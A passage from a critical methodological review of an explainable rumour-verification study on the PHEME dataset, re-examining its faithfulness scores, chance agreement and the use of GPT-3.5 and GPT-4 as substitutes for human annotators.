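The summary of the top 50 per cent with Integrated Gradients has the best published scores for both informativeness and agreement, but it points to the verifier's label only 30.41 per cent of the time and to a different label 46.47 per cent of the time. All the other rows also point to a different label more often than to the verifier's.

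The best row also appears to contain a misprint, since its three figures add up to 98.99 per cent. All the other percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of threads, and each of the other rows adds up to 1,233 threads. In this row, 46.47 per cent is 573 threads and 30.41 per cent is 375, which leaves 285, or 23.11 per cent, but the table gives 22.11. If 23.11 is correct, the most informative explanation is actually the Shapley summary of the top 25 per cent, by two threads. That difference is unimportant in itself, but it's a reason not to make much of the ranking among the six summaries.

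Bilal and colleagues' main result is that their explanations are informative in 77 per cent of cases, against 49 per cent for the other explanations. The 77 is typical of all six summaries, but the 49 is an average over four baselines that score about 33, 35, 69 and 61 per cent. The two single replies chosen by importance lower this average, and nobody choosing between methods would pick either of them. The lead over the strongest baseline, the similar reply, is about 8 points, or just under 100 threads. That is too large to be due to chance in the sample, but it's much less impressive than 28 points, especially since the similar reply needs no attribution method or summariser.

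It is also unclear what produced the lead over the news-style summary, which was uninformative 39 per cent of the time. The two kinds of summary used differently trained summarisers as well as different posts, so the lead alone does not establish Bilal and colleagues' conclusion that summarising selected important posts works better than summarising the whole thread. They do not report giving the opinion summariser the whole thread or randomly chosen posts, which would have separated these effects. Within the six model-centric summaries, the choice of posts made little difference, since using all the positive posts instead of a quarter of them changed informativeness by only about a point.

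The form of the summaries probably helped. The opinion summariser's template includes a statement of what most users think, and the answer descriptions refer to whether users believe, deny or doubt the claim. Seven of the ten explanations in the prompt's examples also report what users or "the majority" think or do. An explanation written in this form is easy for the reader to classify, but bare replies lack this form.

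The evidence that Integrated Gradients gives better explanations than Shapley values is weak, and speed is a much stronger argument for using it. Bilal and colleagues write that summaries based on Integrated Gradients score better on both measures, but this is true only for the top 50 per cent of posts. Shapley values give more informative summaries for the top 25 per cent, and score better on both measures when all positive posts are used.

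Scores range from 11 to 30 per cent in the "faithful" column, but only from 35 to 40 per cent in the last column. Most of the apparent difference in agreement is therefore a difference in informativeness, because an explanation that rarely signals a label has few chances to match one. *Generating Unsupervised Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification* (Bilal, Nakov and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports in a footnote that the ranking stays the same when only informative explanations are counted. That was true of the important replies and summaries in that version. It is no longer true when the later baselines are included, because the news-style summary then scores higher than both summaries of all positive posts, even though it is produced without the verifier.

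### Six explanations of one prediction

Bilal and colleagues give an example of these scores for a thread from the Ottawa shooting of 22 October 2014. The claim was that a Canadian soldier had died, a parliamentary guard was wounded and Parliament Hill was still in lockdown. The verifier predicted "unverified".

| Explanation | Content | Signalled label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important reply | A call for revenge on Muslims | none | uninformative |
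| Most similar reply | The claim again, almost word for word | true | unfaithful |
| Summary of top 25% | The soldier has died. Most users think the media are wrong about the lockdown and that it was a ploy to target Muslims | false | unfaithful |
| Summary of top 50% | The soldier has died. Most users are sceptical, and some ask where the confirmation is coming from | unverified | faithful |
| Summary of all positive posts | The soldier has died. Most users ask about the gunman, and one doubts that the soldier is dead | unverified | faithful |
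| News-style summary of whole thread | Confirmations seem to be arriving, but "I don't think the soldier is dead" | unverified | faithful |

The six explanations of a single prediction received all four possible answers between them. The three summaries with Integrated Gradients started from the same ranked list of posts, but when the top half was used instead of the top quarter, the majority went from rejecting the news reports to waiting for confirmation, and the signalled label changed from "false" to "unverified".

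The main part of the claim was true. WGBH's *Soldier Killed, Suspect Dead in Shooting Near Canadian Parliament* (2014) relays a police statement that a soldier had died at the National War Memorial. IBTimes UK's *Ottawa Shooting* (2014) reports that government officials confirmed the death, and quotes a minister's message of condolence that also mentions the wounded guard. The only explanation that pointed to "true" was the copy of the claim, which counts as unfaithful. The three that count as faithful left the reader in doubt about a death that officials confirmed the same day. The scoring worked as intended, but someone who saw "faithful" in a results table might expect a better explanation than these.

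The copy of the claim arguably should not have counted as informative, but GPT-3.5 answered "true" for it. The copy contains no evidence and no reaction from users, much like the prompt's example about three deaths, where the correct answer was "irrelevant".

The top-25-per-cent summary shows a different weakness. It presents the soldier's death as fact and reports a dispute about the lockdown, but the reader had to give one answer for the whole claim and chose "false". Using a rule that counts verbs, Bilal and colleagues estimate that 22 per cent of PHEME's claims contain more than one thing to check. Explaining those claims properly would require a label for each part, which PHEME doesn't have.

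### Why a single reply usually fails

An importance score measures how far a post moved the verifier's output, and a verifier can learn from anything that tends to accompany a label, perhaps including an angry tone. A post can therefore score highly without giving a reader any reason to believe or doubt the claim. In the Ottawa thread, for example, the reply with the highest importance score has nothing to do with whether the soldier died.

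Most replies aren't much use as reasons. In the part of the data with human stance labels, Kochkina and colleagues count 3,685 comments among 5,568 tweets, meaning tweets that make no clear contribution to settling whether the rumour is true. Bilal and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise comments, and it labelled 64 per cent of the uninformative "most important" replies as comments, compared with 47 per cent of the uninformative "most similar" ones.

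Choosing the reply most similar to the claim works better because that reply is at least likely to be about the claim. But it often just repeats the claim. Most of the informative similar replies supported the claim, so this method tends to produce explanations that suggest the claim is true and leave out whatever else users had found.

A summary is more likely to be informative than a single post because it draws on several posts. If a third of posts take a position on the rumour, and each post is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of six is informative is 1 − (2/3)⁶, or about 91 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for a single post. Real replies aren't independent, and the summariser has to pick out the informative one, which may be partly why over a fifth of the summaries remain uninformative.

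Replies also lose their context when they stand alone. If one user answers the Ottawa post with "he's alive" and another replies to that user with "no, that's wrong", the second user is supporting the original claim, but their reply looks like a denial when read next to that claim alone. Zubiaga and colleagues had annotators label such nested replies twice, once against the rumour and once against the post they answered. Summarising doesn't solve this problem, because Bilal and colleagues first join the selected posts into one continuous text, which no longer shows who was answering whom.

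## Does agreement with the verifier show that an explanation is faithful?

Bilal and colleagues describe label agreement as one of the main ways to assess faithfulness, and cite *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on how researchers define and test faithfulness. The paper supports this test mainly as a way to find evidence against an explanation, because a match between the labels establishes very little.

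### The argument for the test

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, label agreement rests on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They attribute this assumption to other researchers and leave open whether it is true. If it is, an explanation that leads to a different decision from the model's cannot be faithful to the model's reasoning.

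Agreement with the verifier is easiest to measure when the explanation is itself a small model. Suppose an engineer explains a rumour verifier with a rule: answer "false" if most replies deny the claim, and "true" otherwise. The rule can label every thread, and its fidelity is the share of threads on which its label matches the verifier's. A paragraph of text can't label anything, so someone has to infer a label from it. Jacovi and Goldberg mention forward simulation, in which people see the input and the explanation and try to predict the model's output without access to the model.

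Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, built an evaluation on this idea. A classifier labels a text, an explainer picks out a few of the text's words, and a "layperson" tries to recover the classifier's label from those words. The layperson can be a human or a simple model. The score is the communication success rate:

success rate = (texts for which the layperson's label equals the classifier's) / (all texts).

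This is label agreement for a reader who cannot answer "none". On film reviews, a model standing in for a lay reader recovered the classifier's label 93 per cent of the time from the ten words with the highest attention weights in the classifier. The figure was 86 per cent with ten words chosen by gradients and 67 per cent with ten random words. So the score can distinguish a good selection of words from a poor one.

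Label agreement also works when the model is wrong, unlike comparison with a human-written explanation. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, describe a model that predicts B when the correct answer is A. A word-overlap score will be higher if the model's explanation argues for A, even though the model chose B. For much the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided gold labels to evaluate faithfulness. They also advise against asking people whether an explanation is faithful, because anybody who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Label agreement avoids both problems because the reader only names a verdict, which the evaluator compares with the verifier's.

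The PHEME test is looser than forward simulation, however. GPT-3.5 saw the claim and the explanation but not the thread, and had to judge what the explanation showed about the claim. The prompt didn't mention a verifier. A person trying to predict the verifier might take into account that it often answers "true", or that angry replies tend to make it err, but the PHEME prompt gives GPT-3.5 no reason to consider such tendencies. The test measures whether the explanation supports the verifier's verdict, which is closer to plausibility. Treviso and Martins describe their success rate as a criterion of how plausible an explanation is. In the earlier version of their paper, Bilal and colleagues printed the same percentages under "Agrees" and "Disagrees", which are more accurate names than "Faithful" and "Unfaithful".

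### The right label for the wrong reasons

Agreement with the verifier is not sufficient for faithfulness. When Treviso and Martins used news articles sorted by topic, the layperson recovered the classifier's label from ten random words 92 per cent of the time, compared with just under 98 per cent for the best explainer. Randomly chosen words contain no information about how the classifier works, but almost any ten words from a sports report show that it is about sport. Since the classifier was right about 96 per cent of the time, it and the layperson would usually agree on the topic even if they relied on different words.

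A system could score even higher if it received the verifier's label and wrote a persuasive paragraph for it using whichever replies fit. Its agreement could approach 100 per cent without any information about which replies had influenced the verifier. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a similar case, in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to produce text justifying a model's decisions. They conclude that such text is likely to be plausible but is not guaranteed to be faithful.

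They also warn against judging faithfulness by how well people perform with an explanation's help. Their example is an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the model at the right times and make better decisions, even though the highlighting never shows what the model relied on.

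Training an explainer to achieve high agreement can also produce a private code between the explainer and the verifier, with an arbitrary word for each label. Treviso and Martins faced this risk because they trained an explainer and a machine layperson together. To discourage such a code, they banned very common words from the messages and hid the classifier's prediction from the explainer most of the time. They also trained the explainer to predict the classifier's internal state. This worked well on film reviews, where human readers recovered the classifier's label 96.75 per cent of the time from fewer than three words on average.

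It worked much less well when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The machine layperson recovered the classifier's label in 93.5 per cent of cases, but people did so in only 58 per cent, their worst result with any explainer in the experiment. The machine evidently used information in the words that people couldn't. GPT-3.5 had no such training with Bilal and colleagues' summariser, so a private code probably doesn't explain the PHEME scores. Still, the result justifies caution about any system that uses a reader's answers as a training signal.

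The same verdict on a factual claim can also be reached for many reasons. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave three language models 84 false claims that cited real scientific studies, and compared the models' explanations with those of expert reviewers. With the full study and detailed instructions, GPT-5 answered "incorrect" about 75 per cent of the time, but its reasoning matched an expert's for only 32.1 per cent of the claims. Qwen3-32B answered "incorrect" almost as often, at 73 per cent, but matched an expert's reasoning for only 15.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "incorrect" about 45 per cent of the time and matched an expert's reasoning for 8.3 per cent.

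Reasons that differed from the experts' weren't necessarily bad. Ghafoor and colleagues split the explanations into separate arguments and checked whether each argument was supported by the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict. They accepted 81.6 per cent of GPT-5's 158 arguments, although only 19 per cent matched an expert's. A claim can be wrong for several reasons at once, perhaps because the study was small, used mice and measured something else. If a verifier based its verdict of "false" only on the use of mice, an explanation that gave the sample size would still agree with that verdict. Ghafoor and colleagues compared models with experts, so their figures don't measure how often a model misreports its own reasons, but they do show that a shared verdict reveals little about the reasoning behind it.

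### A faithful explanation that fails

Agreement is not necessary for faithfulness either. In the example of the rumour that the Marlow Street bridge had closed because of a gas leak, the verifier might give "false" a probability of 0.36, "true" 0.33 and "unverified" 0.31. It would then predict "false", but only narrowly. An accurate explanation might be that the verifier gave slightly more weight to reports of a film crew than to a photograph of a repair van, and that no reply cited an official source. A reader could easily conclude from this that the rumour is unverified. The explanation would then count as unfaithful, even though it accurately describes the verifier's reasons and uncertainty. Leaving out the repair van would probably improve its score.

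A faithful explanation of a bad reason does even worse. If the verifier predicted "false" because the account that posted the rumour was new, a faithful explanation would say so. Under the PHEME instructions, the reader should probably answer "irrelevant", because the account's age is not evidence about the bridge and no user has taken a position. The explanation would count as uninformative, although an engineer would want to see it more than any of the others. Measuring agreement therefore favours explanations that make the verifier look sensible.

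These cases don't refute Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, which is about explanations that lead to a different decision from the model's. A decision tree determines its own output, but a reader has to apply some rule to a text to reach a decision, and that rule may differ from the verifier's, as with ProoFVer's double negation about *Psych*. A mismatch between the two decisions may mean that the text describes the verifier badly, or that the reader and the verifier draw different conclusions from the same considerations.

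Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, because explanations are approximations and lose information. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, for example by finding the tasks or kinds of input on which a method is faithful enough to be useful. A score of 30 per cent agreement only counts yes-or-no matches, so it does not measure faithfulness by degree. The method could describe the verifier well on 30 per cent of threads, or it could never describe the verifier and still often happen to reach the same label.

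More direct tests of faithfulness have their own difficulties. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the general concept of faithfulness is incompletely specified, so evaluators have to justify their choice of measure for each use. Their analysis covers explanations that select or score parts of the input. All three measures change the input and record how the model's score responds, whereas label agreement uses a single prediction that the verifier has already made. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) still use a reader but also require more than label agreement, because the reader has to predict what the model will do on other inputs.

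### Splitting the PHEME score

Each "faithful" score on PHEME is the product of two rates:

faithful share = informative share × agreement among informative explanations.

Multiplying the informative share by the agreement rate gives 0.769 × 0.396, or about 0.304, for the summary of the top 50 per cent of posts with Integrated Gradients, and 0.328 × 0.349, or about 0.114, for the single most important reply. The summary's score is 2.7 times as high, mainly because its informative share is 2.3 times as high. Its agreement rate is only 1.13 times as high.

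The table below gives this split for every row. The numbers of informative explanations, agreement rates and standard errors are calculated from the published percentages. The last column is the "faithful" score each method would have had if all ten had agreed with the verifier at the average rate for all informative explanations, 37.1 per cent.

| Explanation | Informative, of 1,233 | Agreement among these (%) | Standard error (points) | "Faithful" score (%) | Score with equal agreement (%) |
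|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important reply (Integrated Gradients) | 404 | 34.9 | 2.4 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| Most important reply (Shapley) | 428 | 35.7 | 2.3 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| Most similar reply | 851 | 36.4 | 1.6 | 25.1 | 25.6 |
| Summary of top 25% (Integrated Gradients) | 941 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 29.8 | 28.3 |
| Summary of top 25% (Shapley) | 950 | 37.1 | 1.6 | 28.5 | 28.6 |
| Summary of top 50% (Integrated Gradients) | 948 | 39.6 | 1.6 | 30.4 | 28.6 |
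| Summary of top 50% (Shapley) | 942 | 38.2 | 1.6 | 29.2 | 28.4 |
| Summary of all positive posts (Integrated Gradients) | 926 | 35.3 | 1.6 | 26.5 | 27.9 |
| Summary of all positive posts (Shapley) | 942 | 36.0 | 1.6 | 27.5 | 28.4 |
| News-style summary of whole thread | 750 | 37.1 | 1.8 | 22.5 | 22.6 |

The row for the top 50 per cent with Integrated Gradients uses the corrected count. If the printed "uninformative" figure is right, that row's agreement rate would be 39.0 per cent.

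The last two columns never differ by more than two points, so informativeness alone reproduces most of the published differences. The most similar reply and the news-style summary use nothing from the verifier, and Bilal and colleagues write that they do not expect these explanations to be faithful. Yet their agreement rates, 36.4 and 37.1 per cent, fall in the middle of the range. Explanations built from the posts that influenced the verifier do not clearly beat them, as they should if agreement were a good measure of faithfulness.

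The small differences that remain could easily be sampling error. The standard error of an agreement rate *p* among *n* explanations is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

which comes to 1.6 to 1.8 points for most rows, and about 2.4 for the single important replies because so few of them were informative. The best summary leads the news-style summary by 2.5 points. If the two rates came from separate samples, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.4 points, so a lead of this size would be unremarkable even if the methods were equally good. The whole set of ten rates is no more spread out than one would expect from ten separate samples with the same underlying rate.

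The samples are not separate, because each method explained the same threads. Comparing the methods thread by thread might therefore detect smaller differences, but it would require the individual answers, which the published totals don't include. Some of the summaries may well have a real advantage of a point or two, but the table is not clear evidence of one.

### What chance would produce

Even an agreement rate of 39 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated answers would achieve. Suppose that the reader's label and the verifier's label had nothing to do with each other. They would still match sometimes, and more often if both favoured the same label. For each label, multiply the share of explanations that signal it by the share of threads for which the verifier predicts it, then add the results:

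chance agreement = *s*(true) × *m*(true) + *s*(false) × *m*(false) + *s*(unverified) × *m*(unverified).

The label shares for both the explanations and the verifier should be calculated on the threads with informative explanations. Suppose 40 per cent of these explanations signal "true", 10 per cent "false" and 50 per cent "unverified", while the verifier predicts "true" for 60 per cent of the threads, "false" for 10 per cent and "unverified" for 30 per cent. Chance agreement is then 0.24 + 0.01 + 0.15, or 40 per cent, slightly more than the 39.6 per cent that the best summary achieved on PHEME. If the verifier instead predicted "true" for 20 per cent, "false" for 50 per cent and "unverified" for 30 per cent, chance agreement would be only 28 per cent, and 39.6 per cent would be a respectable result.

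Bilal and colleagues don't publish these shares for the 1,233 threads, so the actual rate of chance agreement is unknown. The available evidence suggests it could be close to the observed rates. According to the counts in *ISBC*, 51 per cent of rumours in the released dataset are true, 20 per cent are false and 29 per cent are unverified. If the verifier's predictions and the signalled labels both had those proportions, chance agreement would be about 38 per cent.

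When Bilal and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, the reader, with human annotators on a smaller sample, about 42 per cent of its labels were "true", 13 per cent "false" and 45 per cent "unverified". If the verifier's predictions followed the dataset's mix of labels, the two would agree by chance 37 per cent of the time, almost exactly the average agreement rate in the table. This estimate is rough, because the sample contained equal numbers of true, false and unverified rumours, and a weak verifier's predictions may not resemble the dataset's mix. But the published results don't rule out that all ten methods agree with the verifier about as often as chance would predict.

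Very high agreement can have the same problem. *NotAI.AI* (2026) describes a system that explains why a detector flags a text as AI-generated, and uses two language models to judge the explanations. The two judges agreed 98.7 per cent of the time on whether an explanation avoided claims about the text's true author, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.394. That implies chance agreement of about 98 per cent, presumably because nearly every explanation passed. Readers could make this correction themselves if papers reported the share of each label along with the agreement rate.

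### When the verifier is often wrong

Agreement above chance would still not establish faithfulness, because an explanation and a verifier can agree simply by both being right. Suppose the verifier is correct on a share *a* of threads and the explanations signal the true label on a share *b*. If their mistakes are independent and fall equally on the two wrong labels, then

agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) / 2.

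When the verifier's verdict and the verdict supported by the explanation are each right 80 per cent of the time, they agree on 66 per cent of threads, even if the explanation contains nothing about the verifier's reasoning. This is well above the 33 per cent agreement expected by chance with three equally common labels.

Now suppose that the verifier is right only 45 per cent of the time and the explanations are still right 80 per cent of the time. Agreement drops to 41.5 per cent. It would be the same if the two accuracies were swapped, although a user would much prefer the explanations that are right 80 per cent of the time.

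Agreement also responds less to better explanations when the verifier is weak. Improving the explanations from 45 to 80 per cent correct raises agreement from 41.5 to 66 per cent if the verifier is right 80 per cent of the time, but only from about 35 to 41.5 per cent if it is right 45 per cent of the time. If the verifier were right less than a third of the time, better explanations would reduce agreement.

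The PHEME verifier is weak, so when an explanation indicates a different label from the verifier's, either the summariser or the verifier could be at fault. The summariser may have misrepresented the important posts, or it may have accurately summarised posts that support a verdict the verifier failed to reach. The published scores can't distinguish these cases, so an engineer couldn't tell from them which component to fix.

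It would also help to report agreement with the true label, as Treviso and Martins did. In their task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, people who saw the words chosen by each of the ten automatic explainers matched the correct answer 8 to 13 percentage points more often than they matched the classifier. With one explainer, they matched the classifier in 72.5 per cent of cases and the correct answer in 83.5 per cent. Often the people were right and the classifier was wrong, but the lower figure alone might suggest that the words had confused them.

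The two scores should stay separate, since Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to gold labels still applies to faithfulness. An explanation shouldn't lose faithfulness points because the prediction it explains is wrong. *REFLEX* already rates consistency with the true label on a separate scale. For PHEME, the additional score would need no new answers from the reader, because journalists have already labelled every rumour. Users most need an explanation to point to the true label when the verifier is wrong, and a table of all three labels for each thread would show how often that happens.

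## Can a language model stand in for the human reader?

Every PHEME score so far is based on GPT-3.5's answers alone. If people would have answered differently, the scores reflect how GPT-3.5 tends to answer as well as the quality of the explanations. Bilal and colleagues compared the model's answers with people's on a sample and concluded that they agreed well enough for the model to judge the rest, but their counts support a weaker conclusion.

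### Two annotators and three models

Bilal and colleagues sampled 50 threads, balanced across the five events and the three veracity labels. Two doctoral students in computer science each judged 300 explanations, six per thread, with the same instructions and worked examples that GPT-3.5 received. They decided whether each explanation was informative and, if so, which label it signalled. Bilal and colleagues compared the students' answers with those of GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5, the March 2023 version used for the main results and one from June 2023.

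| Pair | Same answer on informativeness | Same label, if both found the explanation informative |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 82% | 88% |
| Annotators and GPT-3.5 (March) | 69% | 68% |
| Annotators and GPT-3.5 (June) | 64% | 74% |
| Annotators and GPT-4 | 63% | 80% |

Bilal and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more reliable evaluators, and GPT-4's judgments in the last column are close to people's. But that column leaves out every explanation that either GPT-4 or the human evaluators found uninformative, and GPT-4 found most explanations uninformative.

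The paper's appendix gives the counts behind these percentages, with two apparent misprints. It lists 169 judgements in which GPT-3.5 and an annotator both found an explanation informative, but the number must be 269. Otherwise the counts would add up to 500 instead of 600, and agreement would be 62 per cent instead of 69. It also lists 84 cases in which GPT-4 answered "unverified" and the annotator "false", but the number must be 4. Otherwise GPT-4's label agreement would be 53 per cent instead of 80. The table below uses the corrected numbers and counts each of a model's 300 answers twice, once for each annotator.

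| Judgements, out of 600 | GPT-3.5 (March) | GPT-3.5 (June) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both found the explanation informative | 269 | 236 | 160 |
| Only the model did | 107 | 104 | 30 |
| Only the annotator did | 81 | 114 | 190 |
| Neither did | 143 | 146 | 220 |
| Both chose the same label | 184 | 175 | 128 |
| Same answer overall (same label, or neither informative) | 327 (54.5%) | 321 (53.5%) | 348 (58%) |

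The last row is the fairest comparison, since the reader's actual task was to choose one of four answers. On this measure, GPT-4's lead over the March version of GPT-3.5 shrinks from 12 points to 3.5. The two annotators' agreement with each other works out at about 76 per cent, which is about 20 points higher than the models' agreement with them. The annotators disagreed about informativeness on 54 of the 300 explanations, which leaves about 148 that both found informative and 98 that neither did. They chose the same label for about 130 of the 148, and adding the 98 gives agreement on about 228 of the 300.

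The models also make different kinds of error. When an annotator found an explanation uninformative, GPT-3.5 inferred a label from it 43 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 12 per cent of the time. But GPT-4 rejected 54 per cent of the explanations that annotators found informative, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-3.5. Bilal and colleagues recommend choosing a model according to which kind of error matters more. At the time, GPT-4 cost 20 times as much as GPT-3.5.

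GPT-3.5's most common labelling mistake was to answer "unverified" where the annotator answered "true", which accounts for 58 of its 85 label mismatches (the paper's text gives the total as 75, but the counts add up to 85). In one example from the Sydney siege, the claim was that a sixth hostage had escaped, and the explanation was a reply mentioning a television report that the hostage-taker was getting agitated about an escape. The annotator inferred that an escape had taken place, but GPT-3.5 did not. People often take a news event for granted and comment on its consequences, so a reader who misses such hints will misread many threads. When the model and the annotator both found an explanation informative and the annotator chose "true", GPT-3.5 answered "unverified" 33 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-4. Some of that improvement may come from GPT-4 having already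 rejected the harder cases as uninformative.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two readers who ignored the text would still agree on informativeness about half the time. The annotators found 58.3 per cent of explanations informative and GPT-3.5 found 62.7 per cent informative, so chance agreement is

0.627 × 0.583 + 0.373 × 0.417 = 0.521.

GPT-3.5 and the annotators actually agreed 68.7 per cent of the time. Kappa is therefore

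(0.687 − 0.521) / (1 − 0.521) = 0.35.

The same calculation gives 0.31 for GPT-4 and 0.26 for the June version of GPT-3.5. For the two annotators it gives about 0.63.

Bilal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.441, but it treats GPT-3.5 and the two annotators as a group of three, so the annotators' agreement with each other raises the average. They point out that 0.441 is higher than the kappas Atanasova and colleagues report. Those kappas are a poor guide to whether a model can replace a person, because they measure agreement between people, on different texts and with different answer options.

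The sample is also too small to rank the models on informativeness. With 300 answers per model, each agreement rate has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and probably more because the explanations come from only 50 threads. GPT-3.5's lead of 5 or 6 points over GPT-4 could be due to chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between the models and the second annotator.

### What another reader would do to the scores

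GPT-3.5 rated 63 per cent of explanations in the whole sample as informative, close to the annotators' 58 per cent, because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. GPT-4 rated only 32 per cent as informative. The same summaries would probably have scored far below their headline 77 per cent if GPT-4 had been the reader.

A comparison between methods could still be valid if GPT-3.5's mistakes affected all methods equally, but they probably didn't. In the full evaluation, GPT-3.5 found only about a third of the single "most important" replies informative. Its false-positive rate on those replies can hardly have been higher than a third, yet its average rate in the sample was 43 per cent. If the sample is typical, GPT-3.5 must have made this mistake more often on other kinds of explanation. The summaries are a likely candidate, since their template fits the answer descriptions so well.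 Part of their lead over single replies may therefore come from GPT-3.5 accepting summaries that people would have rejected. A breakdown of the errors by kind of explanation would have settled this, but the appendix does not give one.

GPT-3.5's tendency to answer "unverified" instead of "true" also affects label agreement. It lowered agreement when the verifier predicted "true" and raised it when the verifier predicted "unverified".

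### Newer models and other questions

Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and more recent studies have tested them as judges of related questions. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports the most encouraging results. It compared models' and people's judgements of whether claims from AI search systems were supported. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one annotator on 90.2 per cent of claims and with another on 95 per cent. Half the claims in each sample were ones Gemini had labelled supported and half were ones it had labelled unsupported, so chance agreement was 50 per cent and kappa is about 0.80 and 0.90. GPT-5.2 agreed with the same annotators on 82.4 and 94.1 per cent of claims. Most of its disagreements with the first annotator were over claims that GPT-5.2 labelled overstated and the annotator accepted.

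These figures are far better than the 0.35 for GPT-3.5, but the task was easier in some ways because it had only two main answers and didn't require working out what a group of sarcastic people believed.

Feher, Khered and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-checking Explanations with Transformers*, trained models to grade fact-checking explanations. They paid 41 crowd workers to answer questions about 2,621 generated explanations, with three workers for each, and then trained DeBERTa, a language model often used for classification, to predict the answers. They measured success with Matthews correlation, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The larger of two DeBERTa models scored 0.72 on whether an explanation contradicted the source article, 0.76 on whether it contradicted itself and 0.71 on whether it contained invented facts, but 0.03 on whether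 it was convincing.

Some of that contrast may come from the way Feher and colleagues prepared the workers' answers. All three workers agreed on only 12 to 24 per cent of explanations, depending on the question, while three random answers to a yes-or-no question would agree 25 per cent of the time. Feher and colleagues therefore dropped the less consistent workers and had ChatGPT break ties on contradictions and invented facts, but not on convincingness. DeBERTa thus did well on questions where another language model had supplied some of the answers treated as correct. None of the questions asked which verdict the explanation pointed to, although a check for contradictions could usefully be added to a test that did.

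Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, compared people and models on whether a justification helps a reader spot a wrong answer. Nineteen undergraduates and three small commercial models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) judged answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. Agreement between the models and the students, measured by kappa, was 0.50 when they saw a written justification and 0.065 when they did not.

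The second figure is less alarming than it looks, because Zhu and colleagues had selected problems on which a model's quick judgements without a justification would be right about half the time, while the students were right 84 per cent of the time. This made agreement close to chance almost certain. When the models could reason before answering, kappa without a justification rose to 0.48. The experiment does show that the model should be about as capable as the reader it stands in for. The justifications raised the models' accuracy from 55 to 85 per cent when they answered without reasoning, but the students' accuracy fell slightly, from 84 to 81 per cent. If a model does much worse than people without an explanation, testing the explanation on that model will overstate how much it helps people.

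Models do worse when the question depends on taste or expertise. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three models rated legal reasoning about human rights cases. The models agreed with one another on comprehensiveness much more than the people did (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but each model's correlation with the people's average rating was only 0.16 to 0.33. Because the people's ratings were so inconsistent, their average is mostly noise, and even a perfect judge would probably not reach a correlation much above 0.5. The result is still a reason not to treat agreement between models as evidence that they are right. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) had models judge whether passages from a case were sufficient to explain its outcome, which is closer to informativeness.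 Most of the models had a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 with one legal expert when they received examples, but the test used only 30 documents, so the true values could be quite different.

A language model can agree well with people for a bad reason, such as a shared preference for longer explanations. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), larger models' ratings of explanations were closer to people's. But people and models both gave higher ratings to explanations that were longer or harder to read. Length correlated with people's ratings at 0.46 and with models' at 0.51, so rating explanations by word count alone would have agreed with people fairly well.

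Newer models seem to agree well with people on whether a text supports a claim, but much less well on whether the text is convincing or thorough. Judging which verdict an explanation signals is more like judging support when the explanation mentions a police statement than when it reports the mood of a thread. Anyone with the original annotations could test a current model on Bilal and colleagues' 300 explanations without collecting new human judgements.

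### A reader that skips the explanation

A model can also match people's answers without using the explanation. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 38 people which of two iris species a flower belonged to, and collected 38 sets of answers each from GPT-4o and Mistral. The readers saw the flower's measurements, the average measurements of each species and, in two of three conditions, an explanation of a classifier's decision. Having an explanation significantly changed the accuracy of people and Mistral but not of GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o's ratings for usefulness and trustworthiness were sharply different when the explanation was missing. Readers could have classified the flowers by comparing their measurements with the averages, and GPT-4o may have done that. If so, its accuracy can't be used to judge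 the explanations, and its ratings are only an opinion about them.

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, found signs of the same problem in a much larger experiment. They tested explanations of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a short biography. They gave a language model, the simulator, a description of the task and, in some versions, explanations and examples of the classifier's answers, then had it predict the classifier's answers on new texts. The explanations listed concepts that counted for or against each class. The simulator never saw an explanation of the text it was labelling, since that might have given the answer away. With GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, they ran 24,560 experimental settings for about seven dollars, which no study with human readers could match.

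When the simulator saw the real class names, explanations made no significant difference to its score. Poché and colleagues suspected that it was labelling the texts itself and ignoring the explanations. When they replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", explanations began to help.

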